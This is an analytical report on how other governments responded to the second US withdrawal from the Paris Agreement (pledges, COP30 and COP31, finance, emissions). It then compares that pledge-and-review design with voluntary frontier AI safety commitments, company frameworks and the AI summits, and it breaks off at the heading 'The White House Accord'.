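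Most American lawyers think that a president acting alone may leave a treaty if it permits withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, disagrees and proposes a "mirror image rule", under which leaving requires the same kind of approval as joining. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, also called the withdrawal illegal (AFP, carried by SpaceDaily). But courts have avoided the question since 1979, when the Supreme Court declined to decide whether President Carter could end the defence treaty with Taiwan. According to *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), anyone who sues must also show a specific injury, which is hard when the treaty sets no specific emission cuts and climate change harms everybody.

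Returning is easy under international law, since a country becomes a party to the UNFCCC again 90 days after filing its papers. The dispute is about American law. Galbraith (2020) identifies three routes in *Rejoining Treaties*. A president could ask the Senate for a new two-thirds vote, which would probably fail. A president could treat the convention as an executive agreement, as Obama did with Paris, or ask both houses of Congress to approve it by ordinary legislation. Or a president could rely on the consent the Senate gave in 1992.

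Galbraith defends the third route. Senate resolutions usually contain no clause ending them if the country leaves the treaty, and presidents ratify some treaties years after the Senate approves them. She also argues that a president who can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate should not thereby be able to erase the Senate's vote. Supporters of this view point out that the United States left and rejoined the International Labour Organization and UNESCO without new votes in Congress.

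Those precedents are weaker than they look, because the United States first joined both bodies under ordinary legislation, not by a two-thirds Senate vote. Galbraith acknowledges that no president has rejoined a treaty the way she proposes. Depledge believes that the need for Senate approval means there is "no way back now", and CEI also says that Trump has blocked any return to Paris without a new Senate vote. Scientific American reports that some legal experts also think the Senate's consent lapses when the country withdraws.

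Galbraith's argument seems the stronger one, but its practical advantage is that courts may never rule on it. Judges who refuse to decide whether a president acting alone can leave a treaty are likely to be just as reluctant to decide whether one can rejoin. This is why Nevitt and Patel expect a future president to succeed in rejoining.

Congress could close the route by passing a law that cancels the 1992 consent. In January 2026 the Republican senator John Barrasso and 23 colleagues introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*, which would require Senate approval for entering or re-entering any international climate agreement, including Paris, and forbid federal spending on agreements that lack it. The bill has little chance of passing once Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

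On 16 November 2026, soon after Democrats won the midterm elections, Democratic members of Congress, including the California representative Jared Huffman, presented their plans to other governments at a press conference at COP31 in Antalya. *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that they hoped to rebuild the country's credibility. A majority in Congress can stop Barrasso's bill, but only a president can file the papers to rejoin, so their plans depend on the 2028 election.

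Other governments have good reason to expect that a Democratic president would try to rejoin, since Biden did so on his first day, but less reason to expect the return to last. If the United States rejoined in 2029, it would again have to wait three years before it could give notice of leaving either treaty. The wait would end in the spring of 2032, several months before that year's presidential election.

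## 2025 and 2026: what the other parties did

The Paris Agreement remained in force when the second American withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and no other country has left. It therefore passes the first two tests of survival, as it did after the first withdrawal. However, senior figures in at least two countries openly discussed following the United States out.

### Argentina and Indonesia consider leaving

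In February 2025 President Javier Milei of Argentina told the French publication Le Point that he was thinking of withdrawing from the Paris Agreement. He called the agreement a "fraud" of "cultural Marxism" and had just announced that Argentina would leave the World Health Organization, as Trump had announced for the United States in January, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei says he's considering taking Argentina out of Paris Agreement*. The American withdrawal from Paris may have encouraged Milei, but he had already suggested leaving during his 2023 election campaign, according to Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate policies. His government had also called its delegates home from COP29 in November 2024, two months before Trump took office.

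Milei's government later said Argentina would stay. Leaving would have been harder for him than for Trump, because Argentina's Congress approved the agreement by law. Andrés Nápoli, who runs an Argentine environmental foundation, argued that Milei would commit a crime by leaving without going back to Congress (Changemakr Asia). This supports Werksman's case for having more than one branch of government approve an agreement. Trade probably mattered too. The European Union's trade deal with Argentina, Brazil and their neighbours, which negotiators concluded in December 2024, lets the EU suspend the deal if one of them leaves Paris.

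Neither obstacle made Argentina do much about climate change, and its government is a good example of one that free-rides while staying in the agreement. In April 2026 it dissolved the two directorates that handled climate policy, and in August Climate Action Tracker still listed the country as having no 2035 NDC.

In Indonesia, the world's sixth-largest emitter, the argument for leaving relied on the American example. Hashim Djojohadikusumo, the climate envoy and brother of President Prabowo Subianto, told a forum in Jakarta that Paris was no longer relevant to Indonesia. If the United States did not want to comply, he asked, "why should a country like Indonesia comply with it?" He compared American emissions of about 13 tonnes per person with Indonesia's 3 tonnes, the state news agency ANTARA (2025) reported.

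Indonesia did not act on its envoy's doubts. Within a week the environment ministry had backed membership (Free Malaysia Today's *Indonesia backs Paris climate deals after envoy's scepticism* (2025)). In October 2025 the government filed an NDC under which emissions would peak by 2030 and fall to between 1.26 and 1.49 billion tonnes by 2035, depending on economic growth. The World Resources Institute welcomed the move to an absolute target (*Indonesia Submits Its National Climate Commitment With New Emissions Targets* (2025)). Nobody outside the government knows whether the envoy's doubts weakened the target.

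### The new pledges arrive late

The parties had agreed to submit their 2035 NDCs nine to twelve months before COP30, which set a deadline of 10 February 2025. Only 13 met it, including the United States, whose outgoing government had filed in December.

| Date | Parties with a new NDC |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 27 March 2026 | More than 130 |
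| End of August 2026 | 154 |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 |

The American withdrawal can hardly explain the missed deadline, since Trump signed his order only three weeks before it. Governments had also been late in the previous round, when 75 parties had filed by the end of 2020. By November 2026, 163 of the 194 parties (84%) had filed. In its October report, UNEP counted only around two thirds, probably because it stopped counting earlier or counted the parties differently.

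A count of parties also overstates how many separate decisions governments made. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025), an update for governments, covers 113 parties but only 86 NDCs, because the European Union files one NDC for itself and its 27 members. Of the 49 parties that filed in the six weeks before COP30, 28 were the EU and its members.

Many of the documents are better than their predecessors. The NDC Partnership, a coalition that helps countries write and carry out their plans, reviewed 54 new NDCs from its members. Its report, *How Countries Strengthened Their NDCs in the 2025 Cycle*, found the largest improvements in how governments consulted the public and coordinated ministries. Somalia consulted more than 700 groups, and Rwanda divided responsibility for its plan among five agencies after reviewing how its previous plan had gone. The partnership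 has an interest in reporting progress, but it also admits that donors paid for writing plans more readily than for carrying them out. Few of the NDCs included a formal cost-benefit analysis.

The filing of pledges held up fairly well through the second US withdrawal. The compliance committee cannot penalise anyone, so most of the 163 parties that filed must have done so for reasons other than avoiding a penalty.

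### COP30 and COP31

Governments do much of their collective reviewing at the COPs. COP30 met in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 without a US delegation and produced what the UN Development Programme calls a hard-fought compromise. The parties reaffirmed the 1.5°C limit, adopted indicators of how well countries are adapting to climate change, and agreed to work towards tripling adaptation finance by 2035. They could not agree on a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, so Brazil, the host, took it up as a voluntary initiative outside the formal talks.

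The same dispute blocked the main decision at COP31 in Antalya a year later. Turkey and Australia, which presided jointly, proposed an "Antalya pact" to set out the conference's political conclusions. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable states rejected it in the final hours because it lacked clear language on curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The conference ended 44 hours late, the longest overrun of any COP. At least 90 countries rejected the pact, according to EESI's *COP31 Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter that a Washington environmental institute writes for the US Congress.

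Advocates for developing countries give a different account. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. They write that many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance and on trade measures such as the EU's carbon border charge. The EU reportedly claimed that 130 countries supported the roadmap, while Chatterjee and Kung count more than 100 developing countries in groups that did not. The UNFCCC has fewer than 200 parties, so the two counts overlap, and at least one included countries that were undecided or had not been asked.

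Both accounts describe a disagreement among countries that attended. A skilled American delegation might have found wording that both sides could accept, as American and Chinese diplomats had helped to do before Dubai in 2023. But in Baku in 2024, when President Biden's negotiators were present, governments had also failed to repeat the Dubai language on fossil fuels. The American absence may have made a deal less likely, but it was clearly not the only obstacle.

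EESI notes that a COP does not need a cover decision. The parties at COP31 still agreed on 36 agenda items, according to the presidency's count, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. One of these agreements moves the Adaptation Fund, created under the Kyoto Protocol, entirely to the Paris Agreement. Outside the negotiations, about 80 countries set a goal of meeting 35% of the world's final energy use with electricity by 2035.

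The failures were in the parts of the process that deal with ambition. Governments reached no consensus on guidance about what future NDCs should contain, on the programme for cutting emissions faster, or on reforming how the UNFCCC takes decisions. Chatterjee and Kung explain that under the convention's draft rules such items go automatically onto the next session's agenda. An early draft of the pact, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), would also have asked governments to revisit and strengthen their NDCs before the second global stocktake in 2028. That request was lost when the pact failed, but this may matter less than it seems, because hardly any government had acted on a similar request made in Dubai.

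### Less money from donors

Donors were less supportive after the second American exit than after the first, when several raised their contributions to the Green Climate Fund. As countries met in Antalya, Carbon Brief reported a 70% fall in climate finance pledges, and the parties could not agree on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

New pledges and payments can move in opposite directions for a while, because donors are still paying out earlier promises. According to the draft pact, rich countries exceeded their old goal of $100 billion a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, by a wider margin each year. But all three years came before Trump's second term, and recipients will feel a fall in new pledges only later.

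Part of the retreat had causes other than the American withdrawal from Paris, though it looks like contagion. Britain announced in February 2025 that it would cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. European governments were spending more on defence because of Russia and because they doubted American protection. An American decision about European security affected Britain's climate budget, and it would have done so even if the United States had stayed in Paris.

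### What the new pledges add up to

In October 2026 the UN climate secretariat added up the NDCs of 154 countries, which produce 71% of the world's emissions. It estimated that world emissions in 2035 would be 6% below their 2019 level, or 9% if countries also carried out the parts that depend on conditions such as foreign finance. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of roughly 60%. These figures come from an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*.

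In 2025 the secretariat first estimated a cut of 10%, then raised the figure to 12%, with a range of 7 to 18%, after China, the EU and others had filed their pledges. The 2026 estimate is roughly half as large, probably mostly because it excludes President Biden's pledge, rather than because other governments lowered their ambition. Insurance Journal's *UN Sees World's Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (2025) pointed out at the time that the 2025 estimates still included that pledge.

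Biden pledged to cut US net emissions by 61 to 66% from their 2005 level of about 6.6 billion tonnes, which would leave about 2.4 billion in 2035. If the country emits 4.5 to 5.5 billion tonnes instead, the world total will be 2 to 3 billion tonnes higher. World emissions in 2019 were about 56 billion tonnes on the secretariat's figures, so by a rough calculation, removing the US pledge reduces the promised global cut by about 4 to 5 percentage points.

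That would leave 1 or 2 points of the drop from 12% to 6% to be explained by other causes. In 2025 the secretariat had to guess what the countries that had not yet filed would promise, and some of them promised less than it had assumed. The 12% also seems to be a middle estimate between pledges with and without their conditional parts, so the like-for-like drop is probably smaller than 6 points. These figures show little sign that other governments weakened their pledges after the American exit, and no sign that any of them made up for it.

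Estimates of the same pledges differ by nearly as much as the American share. The Dutch environmental agency PBL estimated a cut of 8 to 9% by 2035 without conditional pledges and 11 to 12% with them (*The new NDCs for 2035*). UNEP's figure of 11 to 15% is higher than the secretariat's 6 to 9% because UNEP measures from 2025, when emissions were higher. Both figures imply emissions of roughly 50 to 52 billion tonnes in 2035.

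Whether the pledges pass the ratchet depends on whether it requires lower targets or faster annual cuts. Suppose a country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 2020 promised 80 million by 2030 and now promises 70 million by 2035. The new target is lower, but the country would still be cutting 2 million tonnes a year. The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* finds much the same for the world as a whole. PBL adds that the gap between the pledges and a path that meets the Paris goal is wider in 2035 than in 2030, because the required path falls faster than the pledges do.

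The pledges were weak even with the American one included. When UNEP assessed the first of them in November 2025, its head, Inger Andersen, said that they "barely move the needle" (Carbon Brief). PIK's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* reports that, by UNEP's figures that year, a path to 2°C required a 35% cut in emissions by 2035 and a path to 1.5°C required a 55% cut.

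### The targets of China, the European Union and India

The three largest emitters still in the agreement strengthened their targets on paper, as did Canada and New Zealand, whose governments have since weakened their climate policies.

| Party | Target for 2030 | Target for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| China | CO2 per unit of output more than 65% below 2005 | All greenhouse gases 7 to 10% below their peak |
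| European Union | At least 55% below 1990 | 66.25 to 72.5% below 1990 |
| India | Emissions per unit of output 45% below 2005 | 47% below 2005 |
| Canada | 40 to 45% below 2005 | 45 to 50% below 2005 |
| New Zealand | 50% below 2005 | 51 to 55% below 2005 |

President Xi announced the Chinese target in September 2025, a day after Trump had called climate change a "con job" at the UN. It is China's first promise to reduce its total emissions, and it covers every greenhouse gas. But China has not said how high the peak will be. If emissions peak near their 2025 level of about 16 billion tonnes, the target allows 14.4 to 14.9 billion in 2035, and a higher peak would allow more. Many analysts had called for a cut of around 30%. China has often promised less than it expected to achieve, so the pledge may reflect caution in Beijing more than the likely path of emissions.

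The EU's odd figures came from an internal dispute. The lower one lies on a straight line from the 2030 target to net zero in 2050, and the upper one lies on a straight line from the 2030 target to a 90% cut in 2040. Member states could not agree on the 2040 target in time for the UN's September deadline, so they offered a range, which they formally filed only days before COP30. Some governments, including Poland's, worried about energy prices and about industries that compete with foreign producers.

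Of the three targets, India's changes the least. In October 2025 the government had still not indicated when it would file its NDC, and the cabinet approved it only in March 2026. The new target lowers permitted emissions per unit of output by less than 4% over five years. If the Indian economy grew 6% a year over that period, emissions could rise by about 29% without breaking the pledge. India also promised that 60% of its power capacity would be non-fossil, and it had passed 50% in 2025, five years early.

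PBL compared fourteen new NDCs from G20 economies with several ways of dividing the world's remaining emissions. Eight were in line with their country's own net zero target. Almost all fourteen matched at least one way of sharing out the cuts needed to limit warming to 2°C, but only five matched any for 1.5°C. The International Court of Justice left open which of these methods a government should use.

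### Canada and New Zealand weaken their policies

Climate Action Tracker groups Canada and New Zealand with the United States as countries rolling back climate action "at a staggering level". Neither the Canadian nor the New Zealand government needed the US withdrawal as a reason to do so.

Canada's consumer carbon price had become unpopular as living costs rose, and the Conservative opposition had campaigned for years to abolish it. Mark Carney abolished it on his first day as prime minister in March 2025, shortly before an election that his Liberals won. That November he agreed with Alberta, the main oil province, to drop a planned cap on oil and gas emissions and suspend clean electricity rules there. In return, Alberta accepted a higher carbon price for industry and support for carbon capture. Carney also wanted to calm separatist feeling in Alberta and sell more oil to Asia.

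Canada wants to sell oil to Asia partly because of American policy. It had sent nearly all its oil exports to the United States, and Trump's tariffs and talk of annexation made that dependence look dangerous. As with British aid, American policies that had little to do with the Paris Agreement pushed an ally towards doing less about climate change.

New Zealand's change of direction began with the election of October 2023, more than a year before Trump's return. The new coalition ended subsidies for electric cars, lifted a ban on new oil and gas exploration, and gave up plans to charge farmers for their emissions. In October 2025 it announced that it would weaken the country's 2050 methane target from a cut of 24–47% below the 2017 level to a cut of 14–24%. Farming produces about half of New Zealand's emissions and much of its export income, and all three coalition parties depend on rural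 votes.

The liberal ACT party, one of the three, questioned membership itself after Trump's order (Table.Media's *After US withdrawal* (2025)). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon refused to leave and warned that foreign customers would punish New Zealand's farmers. The country's trade agreement with the European Union also contains a commitment to Paris that the EU can enforce with sanctions. Trade therefore helps keep New Zealand in the agreement, as it does Argentina and once did Brazil. These trade deals encourage membership as Nordhaus's climate club would, but they hardly affect effort, and all three countries have weakened their policies.

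### Emissions and the temperature projections

The fifth test is whether emissions follow the pledges. UNEP's 2026 report projects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries carry out their NDCs and 2.8°C on current policies. The 2025 report projected 2.3 to 2.5°C under the NDCs and the same 2.8°C on current policies. UNEP attributes the higher NDC projection to the American withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions, according to the Associated Press story *UN projections say world is losing ground* (ABC News, 2026). The gap between the two projections has narrowed to 0.2°C because the NDC projection rose.

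World emissions in 2025, including land use, were 58.4 billion tonnes, about 0.16 billion less than in 2024. Carbon Brief says the difference is too small and the data too provisional to show whether emissions are rising or falling. Fossil fuel emissions rose by 0.4 to 1.1%, but land-use emissions fell by a slightly larger amount, partly because there were fewer wildfires in Africa and South America.

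American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes in 2025, as demand for electricity rose and power companies burned more coal. Every other economy in the top twenty either cut its emissions or slowed their growth. If the American example had already persuaded others to do less, emissions growth would probably have sped up in at least a few of them. But one year is a short time to look for this effect, because most of 2025's emissions came from power stations, cars and factories built long before.

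Climate Action Tracker finds that progress has "essentially stalled" for five years in a row. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, up slightly from the 2.6°C it projected between 2021 and 2024, mostly because of updated data. Meeting the 2030 and 2035 targets in full would lead to 2.6°C, the same as before the new round of pledges. If governments also met their binding long-term targets, warming would be 2.1°C. The most optimistic scenario, in which they also keep every announced net zero promise, remains at 1.9°C.

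The projections stalled despite some progress. Climate Action Tracker notes that clean sources met all the growth in world electricity demand in 2025, that India and China are building renewables at record speed, and that emissions could be close to a peak. New fossil fuel projects and rising energy demand cancelled out the gains.

### Why losing the American targets adds so little warming

When Climate Action Tracker removed the American NDC and net zero target from its model in 2025, projected warming rose by 0.06 to 0.07°C. That seems very little for a country that produces 11% of world emissions.

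The main reason is that removing a target adds only the difference between the emissions a country promised and those it would produce without the target. Long-term warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide people emit, and each trillion tonnes adds about 0.45°C. The United States emits about 5 billion tonnes a year. Suppose it would cut this steadily to zero by 2050 with its targets, but only by half by then without them, and would make no further cuts after that.

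| American path | CO2 emitted from 2025 to 2100 | Warming from it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady cut to zero by 2050 | 63 billion tonnes | 0.03°C |
| Half by 2050, then level | 219 billion tonnes | 0.10°C |
| No cut at all | 375 billion tonnes | 0.17°C |

The difference between the first two paths is 0.07°C. These paths are invented, not taken from Climate Action Tracker's model, but they show that its result is about the right size if cheap clean power and state policies keep American emissions falling. If American emissions stopped falling, the difference would be twice as large.

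UNEP estimates that American policy will add about 0.1°C, but it uses Climate Action Tracker's data and rounds the result, so its estimate is not independent support for this figure. Both estimates hold every other country's targets fixed, so they measure only the direct loss from the exit and leave out contagion. Their small size is therefore not evidence that the exit did little harm.

### Looking for contagion

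The five-year stall is poor evidence of contagion because it began in about 2021, four years before the American exit and just after the United States had rejoined with a much stronger pledge. The exit may still have prolonged the stall. The 2035 NDCs might have ended it if American negotiators had spent 2025 pressing for stronger ones, as they had in 2015 and 2021, but there is no way to test this.

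Even the period before January 2025 is an imperfect baseline. Governments drafted many of their 2035 targets during 2024, when they knew that Trump might win the election and would then probably leave the agreement again. If a government lowered its target in anticipation, the change would appear in the record as a decision made while the United States was still a member.

The fact that parties kept filing is equally poor evidence that contagion did not occur, because India's filing counts the same toward the 163 as a far more ambitious one would.

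We learn more by comparing what governments planned before the American election with what they adopted afterwards, although there are few cases. In November 2023 China and the United States agreed at Sunnylands in California that their 2035 targets would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas. China kept to this after the United States had left the Paris Agreement. Since the two countries had not agreed on how large the cuts would be, we cannot tell from this case whether China would have pledged a cut of more than 10% with a friendlier government in Washington.

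In February 2024 the European Commission recommended that the EU cut net emissions by 90% by 2040. In November 2025 the member states kept the 90% target but allowed up to 5 points of it to come from carbon credits bought abroad, so the cut at home could be as low as 85%. The EU weakened its plan after the American election, but American competition only strengthened a case that others in Europe were already making. Parties hostile to climate policy had gained seats in the European Parliament in June 2024, and manufacturers had been complaining about energy prices since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

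Canada and Mexico depend equally heavily on the American market, but Canada weakened its climate policy, while Mexico filed its first absolute limit on emissions in the same month as Carney's deal with Alberta. Two countries are too few to settle whether those most exposed to the United States weakened most, but the contrast counts against any simple rule that America's trading partners follow its climate policy.

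In the same two years, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the Iran conflict made oil and gas scarce, which gave importers a reason to build renewables and some governments a reason to approve new drilling. Solar panels and batteries kept getting cheaper, which may have hidden some contagion by making pledges easier. The United States was also threatening countries that supported the shipping levy. Bill Hare, who heads the research institute Climate Analytics, told the Associated Press that the United States was using diplomacy to try to make other countries pull back on climate action more generally. A government that gave in to such threats would be responding to coercion rather than to the withdrawal itself.

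The evidence limits how much the American withdrawal can have weakened other parties' commitments so far. No other party left, the large emitters did not withdraw their pledges, and the American target accounts for most of the fall in the UN's total. That rules out the collapse some people feared in 2017, but pledges could still be several percentage points weaker than they would otherwise have been. The fall in finance may also do damage later, by leaving poorer countries unable to carry out the conditional parts of their NDCs.

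The NDCs due in 2030 will be the first that governments write entirely after the second US exit. Even these may not show clearly whether the design survives a major power's withdrawal, because a new American president could rejoin the agreement in the spring of 2029, while other governments are drafting their pledges.

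## 2023 to 2026: voluntary AI commitments and the governments and companies that declined them

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made several agreements that resemble pledge and review, but major governments or companies have declined most of them. In many of the pledges, frontier AI developers (the companies and state projects that train models at or near the current limit of capability) promise to test their models and keep them under control.

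Seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight pledges to President Biden's White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to join, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies that joined early generally scored higher. Signing was easy, so some of the late joiners may have wanted only the good name. But a low score can also reflect secrecy. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and they have good reason not to describe that protection in detail.

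### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, but Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among them. The organisers had approached others, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank.

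Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text of the commitments. The framework must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard brings the risk back below the threshold, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

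Suppose a company decides that a model would be intolerably dangerous if it gave a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. It tests a new model and finds that it does. The company adds filters that block the relevant questions, then tests again. If it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold, it may release the model; otherwise it must hold it back. The company chooses the threshold, designs the tests and judges the result.

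Like a country submitting an NDC, a company writing a Seoul framework decides what to promise, publishes the promise and faces no penalty for breaking it. But the Seoul commitments lack most of the review that the Paris Agreement provides. No body has authority to review the frameworks, and a company need only explain "how, if at all" outsiders help to check them. The commitments set no date for a second round and do not require later frameworks to be stronger. A company may change its approach as long as it publishes its reasons, so it can loosen its framework without clearly breaking the text.

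The UN climate secretariat can add up NDCs because emissions are measured in tonnes. AI risk has no comparable unit, so nobody can add up the companies' frameworks, and every company could keep its promises without anyone knowing whether the combined risk was acceptable.

Probably the most important difference is that companies are subject to governments and states are not. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A government can also turn a company's pledge into a legal duty. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

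### What the signatories delivered

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 companies when the deadline passed on 10 February 2025. Six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Meta, xAI and Mistral were among the ten that had left out at least one component.

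Only 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement met the deadline for their 2035 NDCs, which fell on the same day, so the companies were much more punctual. But most of the late governments filed within two years, while many of the late companies still had no framework long after the deadline. Four more companies had signed the commitments by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, showed that 12 companies had published frameworks and six signatories had published nothing. Of the other two signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI on its own devices.

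*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that all three Chinese signatories were among those without a framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the French developer Mistral still had none in mid-2026. Both remain signatories. A company that ignores the commitments has no reason to leave them, much as a government that misses its NDC has no reason to leave the Paris Agreement.

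*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to determine whether companies had kept them. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

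The nearest AI equivalent to common reporting under Paris is a questionnaire that the G7 launched in February 2025. The OECD publishes the answers in full, which makes them easier to compare than the frameworks. Of the six G7-based developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had submitted answers by mid-2026, but Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

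Some of the companies that did publish frameworks have since weakened the most demanding part, the promise to stop. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had seven outside experts grade nine developers in 2026. According to its report, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that several of the graders share the institute's concerns. That is a reason to discount the grades, but it casts less doubt on the reported changes, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

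Several of the new terms depend on what competitors do:

- In February 2025 Google warned that its use of the safeguards in its framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself room to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.
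- In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause alone with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

These terms are hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which signatories promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous, with no exception for competitors.

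One reasonable argument for such clauses does not apply to climate. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions helps by about the same amount whatever other countries emit. But if anyone can already get a model that helps to make weapons, a second company's filters prevent much less harm. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the result depends mostly on whoever does least. Google similarly wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value unless developers apply them broadly. The argument is weaker for accidents, because a company's precautions against losing control of its own model lower the risk even when a rival takes none.

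The clauses could also let one company's refusal weaken other companies' commitments. Suppose four developers each promise to keep expensive safeguards unless a rival releases an equally capable model without them. If a fifth company that signed nothing releases such a model, the promises would allow all four to reduce their safeguards. Few NDCs contain such clauses, so no climate pledge lapsed automatically when the United States left Paris.

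Companies have also offered to do more if others do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms. Their proposals resemble the conditional climate laws that Heitzig and colleagues proposed, but lack the precise terms of those laws. The Future of Life Institute notes that the companies' proposals do not define what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide.

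The timing and wording of the weaker pledges suggest a broader cause than the influence of the companies that never signed. Google added its warning only nine months after Seoul, and the four companies compete mainly with each other. A developer worried about its rivals would probably have wanted such a clause even if every Chinese company had signed. The finding also concerns only what the policies permit, and is not evidence that a company has already released a less protected model because a rival did.

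Companies can revise their frameworks far more often than governments renew NDCs. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight revisions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it gives outsiders little time to judge a company against one version before the next replaces it.

### The summits go on without a steady membership

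Governments have also issued their own statements at the AI summits, and different major powers have not signed different ones. The United States, Britain and China all signed the first declaration, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which governments issued alongside the company commitments in May 2024, but did sign in Paris in February 2025.

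In Paris, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit declaration, which called for AI that is inclusive, sustainable and safe. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. About 60 countries signed anyway, including France, China and India.

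The US refusal did not last. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that presented its measures as voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so its endorsement did not signal a change of position on binding rules.

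Over the next twelve months, one refusal did not end the summits or keep the refusing governments away. This is weak evidence about AI rules, because the declarations required almost nothing of anyone. They also have no members, so a government that declines one does not withdraw from anything and can sign the next.

The summits were less effective at following up the Seoul commitments. The companies' frameworks were due in Paris, but governments did not formally review them there. The American refusal cannot explain this, since France had already built the agenda around investment and the public benefits of AI. In New Delhi, leading developers made new pledges to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These pledges may be useful, but they did not renew or strengthen the promises about dangerous models.

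### Meta declines the European code

The European Union backs its voluntary code with a binding law, the AI Act, which has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum fine would be around $6 billion.

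The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it that month, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Anthropic and Google later announced that they would sign. OpenAI and Mistral also signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta refused to sign the code but still has to meet the Act's requirements, and must show in some other way that it does. A country outside the climate treaties is in a similar position under the International Court of Justice's opinion, except that the Court cannot fine it.

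A developer can avoid the Act only by keeping its models out of the European market. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it decided not to release a model that could process images in the EU, mainly because of uncertainty about data protection rules. Leaving Europe completely would be expensive because the market is large, but delaying or withholding one model would cost much less.

The prospect of enforceable rules seems to have affected even Meta, which declined the code. The Future of Life Institute observes that Meta and four other developers published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's ranking. These frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds in places, and four of the five companies had weakened their promises to pause. The law may have led the companies to describe their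 precautions in more detail but not to accept the most demanding ones.

Meta's refusal has not started a general boycott of the code in the sixteen months since. The enforcement powers are only four months old, so companies have had little time to decide whether to comply, contest a decision in court or withhold models from Europe. Any of these could take years to resolve.

### The White House Accord

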